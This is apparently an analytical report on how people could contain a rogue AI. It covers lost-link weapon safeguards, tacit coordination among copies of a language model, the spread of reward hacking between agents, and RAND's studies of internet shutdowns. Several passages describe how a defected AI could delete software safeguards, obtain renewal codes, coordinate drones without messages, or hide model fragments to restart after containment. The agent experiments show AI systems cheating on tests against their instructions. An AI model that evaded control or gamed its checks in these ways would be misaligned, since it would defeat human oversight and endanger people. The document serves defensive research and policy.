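The 2023 text lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure", and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. But it adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

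Neither version covers mines or unarmed machines, and the current one also leaves out systems that are not weapons. If the hundred drones were American, the directive would cover them because they carry warheads, but the robots that recharge them would be exempt. The AI system that assigns their targets might be exempt too. CSIS wants the Pentagon to close this gap by counting any software that can select and attack targets as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs on a drone or commands one from elsewhere.

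Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also thought that it did not radically alter the policy, but criticized it for leaving many of the old weaknesses in place.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Monitoring and correction normally require a communications link, and the memorandum has no rule for what should happen without one.

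Another provision requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system without federal knowledge and approval if American forces depend on it. SpaceX's treatment of Russian troops shows why an army would want this protection. But a manufacturer's off switch is also one of the few controls that a rogue AI system inside the armed forces might not be able to reach. The provision still permits such a switch if the government approves it.

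Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite in a letter to the defence secretary on 12 June, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He added that an enemy might deliberately cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon, to get the host country to restrict American bases. EPIC, a privacy organisation, criticised the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for paying only "lip service" to civil liberties.

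Just Security asked for more precise definitions instead of an overhaul. Semi-autonomous weapons may attack a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks. An operator could decide if the link were working. If it were cut, the drones' behavior would depend on how their programmers had interpreted "specific target group".

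The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no public version of the new directive appears to have been released by early December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing for many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for the military's drones is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

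Congress may also put rules into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to have methods for human intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control helps only if a person can reach the machine, by radio or on foot. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and describes the Senate text's path to final passage as uncertain.

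### Commander's intent and permissions that lapse

Many military engineers regard a lost link as a problem to overcome. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, the American intelligence officer Matthew Corbett proposed giving drones a version of "commander's intent". This is a short statement of the result a commander wants and the key tasks that lead to it, written so that soldiers who lose contact can adapt when the original plan fails.

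Corbett describes a drone that is searching for enemy equipment when jamming cuts it off from its operator. It switches to a stored list of key tasks and visits the search areas in order. When it recognises an item on its target list, it calculates the item's position. It then flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns and it can report. The drone itself does not fire, though artillery may soon fire at the coordinates. Corbett thinks the necessary technologies exist but that no single military drone combines them all.

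Commander's intent would be a more flexible form of prior instruction, so a force that had it would lose less from a cut in communications. If the force defected, that intent could be the AI system's own. Even flying back to report would help a rogue force, because it would carry information out of a jammed area without radio.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed the opposite problem in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He asked when a weapon should lose permission to attack and how it should regain it. Suppose a drone may attack only while its link, navigation and cameras are all working well. Jamming breaks the link, so the software withdraws permission, but then the link returns for a second. If the software restores permission immediately, an enemy who switches a jammer on and off can influence when the drone is allowed to fire.

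Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. To regain permission, a drone would need sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent sensor, fresh input from an operator, or a combination of these. Each restored permission would apply only to the evidence behind it, so a drone that had regained permission to attack one truck could not attack another. Testers would try to defeat the recovery rule and record what the weapon was allowed to do at each moment. Oktenli would let the required evidence vary, since a gun defending a base against a mass attack can't wait as long as a drone circling near civilians.

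One objection is that enemies would jam constantly to create a safe area for themselves. Oktenli replies that a drone could lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, observe, follow a target or relay data. It might also be allowed to attack certain targets that several of its own sensors can confirm.

This answer only partly meets the objection. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds of clear signal to regain its permission to attack. A jammer that transmits for one second in every 25 would keep the drone from attacking while transmitting only 4 per cent of the time. It would use less energy than a constant jammer and be harder to locate. The delay therefore stops an enemy from tricking the drone into firing, but it also makes the drone's attacks easier to block. Armies may resist the rule or shorten the delay for this reason. Human forces facing rogue drones would benefit from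 a long delay, provided the drones still obeyed it.

### Mines that have to stop working

Designers had to deal with weapons beyond anyone's control long before weapons had radio links. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. Unanchored mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

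A simple mechanism can disarm the mine. For example, the pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so that the firing circuit opens when the cable snaps. But the rule is effective only if the mechanism works. In March 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine, Turkish divers had to defuse mines that had drifted close to the Bosphorus.

A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set numerical standards for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines altogether for the countries that joined it.

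Talks on autonomous weapons under the same UN convention have produced nothing as exact. In 2023 the countries' expert group agreed by consensus that states should, when necessary, limit the duration, area and scale of such a weapon's operation. The United States and several allies listed self-destruction and self-deactivation among the possible safeguards in a proposal that year. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had still not reached their main goals, partly because countries define autonomous weapons differently.

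A time limit would matter more than most other rules in a defection because it doesn't depend on contact. But the 2023 conclusion doesn't set a number of days or a permitted failure rate, and it doesn't require the limit to be built into hardware.

### Safeguards outside the AI system's control

If an order to land, a boundary on a map and Oktenli's slow recovery exist only in software, an AI system that has defected could delete them. It could also wait until the day of the revolt to delete them, so that the drones would pass every test before then.

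Both versions of Directive 3000.09 require "appropriate" safeties and anti-tamper mechanisms in hardware and software. Neither specifies that a safety must be out of reach of the AI system it restrains. Several kinds of safeguard could meet that standard, though each has a gap:

| Safeguard | Why software alone can't remove it | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited battery | The energy runs out | The depot recharges the drone |
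| Arming pin that a person pulls before launch | It physically blocks the warhead | Drones already in the air have no pin, and a robot could pull the rest |
| Separate receiver that can end the flight | It has its own radio, battery and circuit | Jamming may block the signal |
| Arming permission that expires | A separate circuit disconnects the detonator | The AI system obtains the codes that renew it |

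American test ranges already use separate receivers to destroy missiles and drones that stray off course. Engineers can build these receivers to act when the signal disappears, so that jamming triggers them instead of blocking them. Losing a test missile to a radio fault is acceptable on a range, but in battle the same design would let an enemy bring down the whole fleet with a jammer.

An expiring permission is a compromise. Suppose each warhead has a circuit that disconnects the detonator unless it has received a new code in the past 30 minutes, and only people can issue the codes. The defenders cut the links just after a renewal, when 40 drones are in the air and 60 are at a depot with orders to launch five a day. The 40 can still attack, because their permission lasts longer than their 25-minute batteries. The 60 at the depot lose their permission before any of them takes off. The cut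 therefore lowers the maximum number of attacks from 100 to 40, and the danger from explosions ends within half an hour instead of 12 days. Most of this benefit would be lost if the depot launched all its drones in the first ten minutes, and a drone with a disabled warhead could still crash into somebody.

With such a circuit, the usefulness of cutting communications depends on how long each permission lasts. A ten-minute permission would give rogue drones little time, but an enemy could disarm loyal drones with a short burst of jamming. A week-long permission would survive almost any jamming, but it would also let the depot keep launching for seven days.

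People would also have to keep issuing the codes. Renewing a hundred permissions every half hour is dull work, and a busy headquarters might give the job to the same AI system that flies the drones. That system could then store the codes at the depot and renew the permissions by cable during a blackout. Maintenance robots could also bypass the circuits, and a drone with a bypassed circuit would look and fly like any other, so inspectors would have to open a sample of warheads by hand from time to time.

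## Experiments on AI agents: acting together with and without messages

Lost-link rules and expiring permissions restrain each weapon separately. Suppose these safeguards fail and human forces cut every link between the hundred drones. Iran's crews could fall back on prewar orders, but the AI system might not have sent the drones any plan before the cut. The drones could then act together only by making matching choices without messages. Computer scientists have studied the limits of this kind of coordination for decades, and researchers have recently begun to test how well language models do it.

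### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

The coordinated-attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978, concerns two divisions of an army camped on opposite sides of an enemy. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Their generals have not yet agreed on a plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

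General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and A won't attack without it, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of confirmations is enough. Suppose a plan guarantees a joint attack and needs five delivered messages. The general who sends the fifth never learns whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the fifth message is lost, or the plan would fail. So four messages would have been enough. The same argument reduces four to three and eventually to zero, but without any messages B would never have heard of the attack.

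The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one of these levels of knowledge.

Halpern and Moses illustrate the idea with a puzzle about two children who have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see only the other's forehead, so both know that somebody is muddy. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each realises that the other would have said yes the first time on seeing a clean forehead. Both children already knew what the father announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

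A communications blackout is more like being told privately, because each drone can detect only that its own link has failed and can't tell a blackout from a broken antenna. Under a standing rule such as "if the links fail, attack at noon the next day", it couldn't tell whether the others would attack too. A lost connection would be a very poor signal in Russia, where mobile internet fails somewhere almost every day. A power cut that darkened a whole city would be a better signal, since every drone overhead could see it and assume that the others had seen it too.

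Units can also share common knowledge from the start if someone gave them all the same information beforehand. *Common knowledge revisited*, a later paper, gives the general result that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been so without them. Cutting links can therefore keep machines from being certain about a new plan, but it doesn't remove a plan they already share.

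The theorem gives defenders limited protection because it rules out only certainty that the generals will attack together. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the problem usually leaves out what the generals stand to gain or lose. Suppose the enemy stops 40 per cent of messengers. General A sends three and attacks at dawn whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one arrives. B never attacks alone, and A attacks alone only if all three messengers are stopped, which happens about 6 per cent of the time (0.4³). Many generals would take that risk. A rogue AI system might accept a much larger risk, since it would lose only some drones in a failed attack. Defenders therefore can't rely on partial jamming to prevent a joint attack.

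### How often language models match

If no messages get through, each drone has to guess what the others will do. People are often good at this. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students to choose a time and place to meet in New York without talking to one another. The most common answer, according to *Schelling coordination via agentic loops*, was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. This is a Schelling point, also called a focal point, like the station clock where two lost friends might meet.

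*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 301 people in the United States with 16 language models on 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world" or "name any color". Some subjects only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match another subject's answer without communicating, and the rest had to give a different answer from another subject. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction, with no memory shared between copies. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

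| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies matched more than twice as often as people did. Much of this came from similarity alone, since they agreed 58 per cent of the time even when they had no reason to. Gemma3-27B had the highest match rate, 92 per cent, but it seems to have just repeated its usual answers, because its copies still matched 93 per cent of the time when told to differ.

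Most of the other models did adapt. They gave the answer "1" about 6 per cent of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79 per cent of the time when they had to match another player's answer. They apparently chose it because another model was likely to choose it too. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy raised the match rate by less than two percentage points.

Models from different companies can also find focal points, though less reliably. A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *Can LLMs coordinate?*, gave 75 short prompts to five such models and told them to match one another's answers. They did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital, and less well on open-ended ones. GPT-5, the best of the five, averaged 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible four, or 46 per cent.

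Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of seven models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. When the options were different prizes, people mostly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate. This difference would matter little to a rogue force, whose drones have to match one another rather than people.

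Letting a model reason for longer did not improve its coordination. The model gpt-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option on the list, which works only if every copy has the list in the same order. Two drones that sorted their targets by distance would have different lists because they would be measuring from different places.

More capable models did very well in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 one-round games in which each player knew that the others were running the same model. A score of 1 was the best joint outcome, and 0 was a game-theory benchmark for players who can't coordinate. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four.

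Groups of four to six did much worse. In games that rewarded two teams for making similar choices, Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in the team games, scored 0.13 with two options and −0.12 with three. The researchers tested only smaller, openly available models in teams because running the two stronger ones would have cost too much, so it remains unclear how well a large group of strong models would coordinate.

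The similarity that lets copies of a model make the same choice without messages also makes them predictable. If human forces had the same model, they could run it thousands of times with the information the drones probably had, find the most common meeting place and wait there. The drones could avoid this by using a secret rule to choose the place, but they would need to have received it before communications were cut.

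### Ten possible attack times

Groups find it harder to match than pairs do, partly because each extra member is another chance for a mismatch. Suppose the drones can attack at any of ten times, and each copy picks noon with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other nine times at random. Two copies then match about 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10 per cent if both choose entirely at random. In a group of ten, all the copies pick noon only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰).

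*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for the chance that *N* copies, choosing independently, all pick the same option. If the options have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that chance is *p*₁ᴺ + *p*₂ᴺ + ….

| Copies | Chance that all pick noon | Average number that pick noon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 35% | 9 |
| 100 | about 1 in 38,000 | 90 |

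The last column matters more for an attack. A hundred drones would almost never all choose noon, but about 90 would arrive together, three times as many as the defenders in the earlier example could shoot down in one raid. Cutting communications could reduce the chance of perfect agreement nearly to zero and still leave a very dangerous attack.

The match rates from the experiments support the same conclusion. If each question had one clear favourite, a match rate of 72 per cent between two copies would mean that each picked the favourite about 85 per cent of the time. About 85 of the hundred drones would then turn up together. This estimate is rough, because the copies agreed much more on some questions than on others.

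### Dividing up the targets

Copies of one model are much worse at dividing up work. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, copies told to give different answers still gave the same one 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap. They tested two copies of a model on a game with eight targets and a ten-step limit. In one version, a copy could take a target only if the other had not picked it in the same step. Copies that simply reasoned about what they saw finished 41 per cent of these games. After both picked the same target, they often changed their minds in the same way and collided again. When both copies instead had to pick the same target, they finished 97 per cent of the games.

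Asking each copy to predict what the other would do raised the success rate to 73 per cent when the copies had to split up, but lowered it to 87 per cent when they had to agree. The researchers also tried labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower", and telling each to work out a division of labour for the whole team and then do its own part. With this method, the copies finished over 99 per cent of the games in both versions.

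A fleet may therefore not need a rule such as "drone 37 takes target 37" before communications are cut, because drones with different serial numbers could work out such a rule on their own if they all saw the same targets. But Yuan and colleagues wrote the method into the copies' instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that copies would think of it unprompted.

Random choice is a cruder solution. If a hundred drones each picked one of a hundred targets at random, they would cover about 63 targets on average. More than a third of the fleet would be wasted on duplicates, but the drones would need no messages, labels or agreement. Language models are imperfect at choosing randomly. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 answers and pick one at random, copies still agreed 12 per cent of the time. A random-number generator on each drone would solve this problem.

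### How copies drift apart

In nearly all these games, the copies received the same information. This matters because, as Ballestero and colleagues show, two copies of a program always match if they get the same input and use no randomness. If their inputs differ, they may not. Halpern and Moses similarly define what a machine knows as depending only on its starting information and what it has observed since.

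After a cut, those observations soon differ. Suppose half the drones are over a town where nothing is happening, and each picks noon with probability 0.9. The other half are over another town, where they can see an air-defence unit that will leave in the afternoon, so each picks dusk with probability 0.9. Two drones over the same town still match 81 per cent of the time, but two over different towns match only about 2 per cent of the time. That is worse than choosing at random, because what each drone sees leads it to strongly favour a different time.

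If the hundred drones were spread over five towns and the evidence in each town pointed to a different time, about 19 would attack at each of the five times, and the defenders could handle groups of that size. The differing evidence would split the force without anyone having to shoot down a drone first. Human forces might encourage this by using decoys to make the situation look different in each town.

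A capable AI system would probably anticipate the problem. Each drone could ignore local conditions and choose something that all the others were sure to know, such as noon on the first day of the next month. The models that switched to the number 1 reasoned similarly. Drift is therefore likely to harm the choice of a time and place less than it harms decisions that need fresh information, such as which targets are still standing or how many drones are left.

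There is some experimental evidence of drift. When Ballestero and colleagues gave copies of a model different personal backgrounds to play, the copies agreed less often. But none of these experiments kept copies apart for days while each collected its own records.

The experiments were also text games. The agents received complete and accurate instructions, never had to deal with smoke or a damaged camera, and lost only a game if they failed to match. Real drones in combat would probably do worse. However, the agents had no chance to prepare, whereas a rogue AI system could spend weeks choosing meeting places and testing whether its copies agreed on them.

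### Behaviour that spreads through links

Communication links can spread behaviour as well as plans, because AI agents copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to get around the test and told them to report the problem instead. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents in teams who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

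Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

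Some agents cheated even without seeing others cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when they had no earlier work to look at. Some agents in the networks may therefore have cheated because honesty didn't seem to work.

Cheating also spread without a planted cheater in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, reports that one of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems found a flaw in the scoring system. The exploit spread through a shared library and later through direct messages, although some agents objected.

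Cheating on a programming test is a much smaller step than turning weapons on people, and an agent that cheats may never attack anyone. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But if defection did spread in this way, it would need very little communication. Each agent in the networks saw the work of only six others, so short-range radio could be enough to spread a revolt between drones after the internet and satellites were cut off.

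### Cutting early or late

Timing would then matter a great deal. Suppose defection spread through the hundred drones as fast as cheating spread through Vaid's networks. If human forces isolated every drone after the first round, about 11 would have defected, compared with about 30 if they waited three more rounds. The later cut would protect the other 70 but would not stop the extra 19, which would no longer need another drone's example to defect.

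Vaid also tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on cheating when given a new problem and no teammates' work to look at. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had never seen a cheat. The conversation still contained the earlier cheat and its acceptance, though the model itself had not changed, and cutting an agent's links would leave that record in its memory.

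The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Of these fresh agents, 39 per cent cheated, against 32 per cent in the comparison group. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. This may be because nothing in those networks was marked as accepted, so the agents had seen others cheat but had not seen anyone approve of it. Whether the habit persists seems to depend on what an agent remembers and on whether the cheating appeared to be allowed.

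This suggests that restarting a machine with a clean memory might undo some of what it had picked up from others. Human forces would have to restart it before cutting communications or reach it in person afterwards. A restart would not help if the AI system had become hostile during training, because the hostility would be in the model rather than in its memory.

Cutting links has a drawback here too, because it also blocks warnings. In one experiment by Vaid's team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they could see one cheater and no warning. One message from an honest agent, pointing out the faulty test and the rule, reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. Warnings also worked in the large networks, where they reduced cheating from 30 per cent to 12 per cent. They were much less effective after the cheat had been accepted. In another experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite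 a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

A blackout early in a revolt would therefore stop loyal AI systems from warning one another when warnings work best. Disconnecting only the systems that had already defected would be better, because the others would no longer see the defectors' bad example but could still receive warnings. Human forces would have to identify the defectors quickly, though, and a system that had defected quietly could keep influencing its neighbours until somebody noticed.

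## RAND's studies of shutting down the internet against a rogue AI

Disconnecting a few defectors does little once an AI system has spread to thousands of computers around the world, so people sometimes propose shutting down the whole internet instead. Vermeer examined that idea for RAND in November 2025, and said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people suggest such "wild options" without asking whether they would work or do as much harm as good.

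Vermeer imagines an AI system that is spreading worldwide, can run without human maintainers, and threatens people on a large scale. He looked for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out quickly and alone. He chose three: an internet shutdown, nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, and other AI programs that would fight the rogue one. The shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to keep existing copies from coordinating.

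### Three ways to shut down the internet

One method is to withdraw routes worldwide, as Egypt did for its own networks in 2011. About 200,000 separately run networks make up the internet, but a small group of carriers, called Tier 1 providers, form its backbone. They own lines in several countries and exchange traffic with one another for free. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if they all withdrew their routes at once.

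The American government would need to control nearly all these carriers at once and halt their routing quickly. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a full list. Monitoring systems would also detect the disturbance and might automatically reverse it. The plan also depends on the AI being unable to build fast new routes through smaller and private networks. Vermeer finds this especially doubtful, because a capable AI could use machines it already controlled.

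Officials could instead revoke the security certificates that some networks use to check routing announcements, which would make those networks reject the carriers' routes. But few networks use this system. In an unrepresentative 2022 survey, only 15 per cent of participants had reviewed or tested a trial version.

Another target is the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The system's top level consists of 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Twelve organisations operate them, nine based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks targeting the DNS may be the more practical method, because all 12 operators are in the United States or allied countries.

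The approach would work only if the United States could take over all 12 operators at once, if stored copies of the directory did not fill the gap, and if the AI needed the directory. Stored copies would fill the gap for a while, and Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. The AI could carry on for much longer by using numerical addresses directly, which most people couldn't do because they don't know the addresses, even their own bank's. A list of a million ordinary addresses takes up 4 megabytes, at four bytes each. The list would slowly become outdated, but copies of the AI could tell one another about changes.

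The most physical method is to disconnect undersea cables and internet exchange points, where networks connect. The world has over 1,500 active exchange points, by one count, and over 600 cables, including planned ones. Traffic is unevenly spread among them. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic.

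But much of that traffic could take other paths. Big technology companies have private lines that bypass the exchange points, and satellites and connections within countries would keep working. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Vermeer considers this physically impossible in any useful time, and thinks that even a robust partial shutdown would require rebuilding the internet so that people could disconnect it quickly.

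Ross Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the RAND paper, later argued that even a partial shutdown can be disruptive. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) still expected the AI to keep spreading around the world after a partial shutdown. As with cable faults, the disruption would delay sending copies of a large model far more than sending short orders.

### Finding the copies that remain

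Even a successful route withdrawal would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and Vermeer makes the same point about the other two methods. Copies of the AI would still be running on every computer they had reached. People would have to find and delete them, and organise that work without the internet.

Finding copies of the AI during a shutdown would be slow, because engineers normally download security tools and compare findings online. Somebody would have to work out how to recognise a copy, put a detection program on portable drives and deliver the drives to data centres by road or air. If the AI changed how it hid its copies, they would have to deliver a new program the same way.

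The search would also have to find almost every copy. Suppose the AI has 10,000 copies and engineers find 99.9 per cent of them, leaving ten. If every copy makes one more each hour after the internet returns, there will be over 10,000 again within ten hours.

For this reason, Gruetzemacher wants the threat removed before anyone restores the links. An AI could prepare for the search by splitting its model into pieces and hiding them on many people's phones and home computers. A small program would monitor the news for signs that the authorities were lifting restrictions, then restart the AI from those pieces. Governments could prevent this by leaving the networks off or replacing the equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do so unless the damage were almost existential.

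Vermeer suggests that other AI programs might help fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, while a "hunter/killer AI" would seek out its copies and delete them. He thinks these programs are more likely to succeed than the other options, but they are still highly speculative. A hunter might be too weak if humans restricted it enough to stay in control. But governments could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. The AI researcher Nate Soares broadly agreed with the paper's conclusions but told Vox that he was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

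Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also differ on when to release these programs. In Vermeer's example, the release comes before the internet shutdown. Gruetzemacher would mainly use the programs after containment, because they can't immediately cut off what the rogue AI needs to operate. But a hunter program normally spreads through the same networks as its target, so if engineers released it after a shutdown, they would have to carry it to each isolated site.

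### Harming the AI more than the human response

Vermeer's most useful test for a drastic measure comes from his discussion of nuclear weapons. A warhead exploding high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna.

The strongest part of each pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres. The United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would protect many computers, since metal walls without windows reduce the field to a tenth of its strength. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

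Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it harmed the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it harmed people's ability to survive and respond. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover while people still lacked the power and communications to fight it.

Vermeer states this test only for the pulse, but it is just as useful for an internet shutdown. Attacking the DNS seems likely to fail the test, because the AI can switch to numerical addresses much more easily than people can. Cutting cables is harder to judge, because it would hinder copying, which matters to the AI, but also disrupt the banks and supply chains that people depend on.

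Preparing backup systems for food, medicine and government would reduce the harm a shutdown does to people without making it less effective against the AI. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected society to cope, and that an AI might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it expected them to order one.

Gruetzemacher also proposes that authorities use a measure once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. This threshold can give a different answer from Vermeer's test. Suppose a rogue AI is causing $100 billion of damage a day, and a shutdown would cost $60 billion a day. The shutdown meets Gruetzemacher's threshold, but it fails Vermeer's test if the AI can still coordinate by satellite while the teams hunting it lose contact.

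A threshold based on damage already done could also delay action for too long. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It also finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. A workable threshold would therefore have to count the damage officials expect as well as what they can already see.

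### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also explored how officials might decide whether to disconnect. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency that was run four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players took the roles of the US president's senior national security advisers.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
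|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former top officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people from government.

On the first turn, players learned that a cyberattack had struck autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war and might require the United States to move forces towards Taiwan, but that if a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, so they also looked for steps that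 made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate with humans, and their motives were unknown.

In every run, players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected and isolate critical infrastructure from attack. They doubted that the United States could shut down all of these machines at once, and asked for ways to disconnect only the most dangerous ones. The counterattacks they discussed on the second turn ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

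The players lacked much of the information they needed for a selective cut. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They were also unsure how much their emergency measures would harm society. Any shutdown would require help from companies, including foreign ones, because many of the robots might be imported. Some players wanted physical switches built into the machines in case the AI had compromised the software.

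Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications too, so officials would need a separate, trusted way to communicate. Players in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital, and that a private channel prepared in advance would help.

The exercise doesn't show whether disconnection would work, because RAND wrote both turns beforehand and did not simulate a shutdown's effects. RAND also told players that the government was considering a shutdown of digital systems, which may have encouraged them to discuss it. The players' uncertainty about what to disconnect is more revealing, because it suggests that even experienced officials had no plan ready.

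### Smaller cuts and emergency shut-offs

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting a data centre's power. He thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy, and prefers them where responders can identify specific targets. Much of the work on emergency shut-offs published in 2026 concerns these local measures.

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) rank six responses, from monitoring to cutting electricity from the grid. The fifth, forcing others to disconnect a network, is difficult even for one data centre. Officials might have to contact several carriers, exchange points and the building's operator, and one missed connection could leave the AI online. The legal powers for this are unsuitable or untested. Cutting grid power may not work quickly either, because backup power kept data centres running in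 two recent events when they lost their grid connections.

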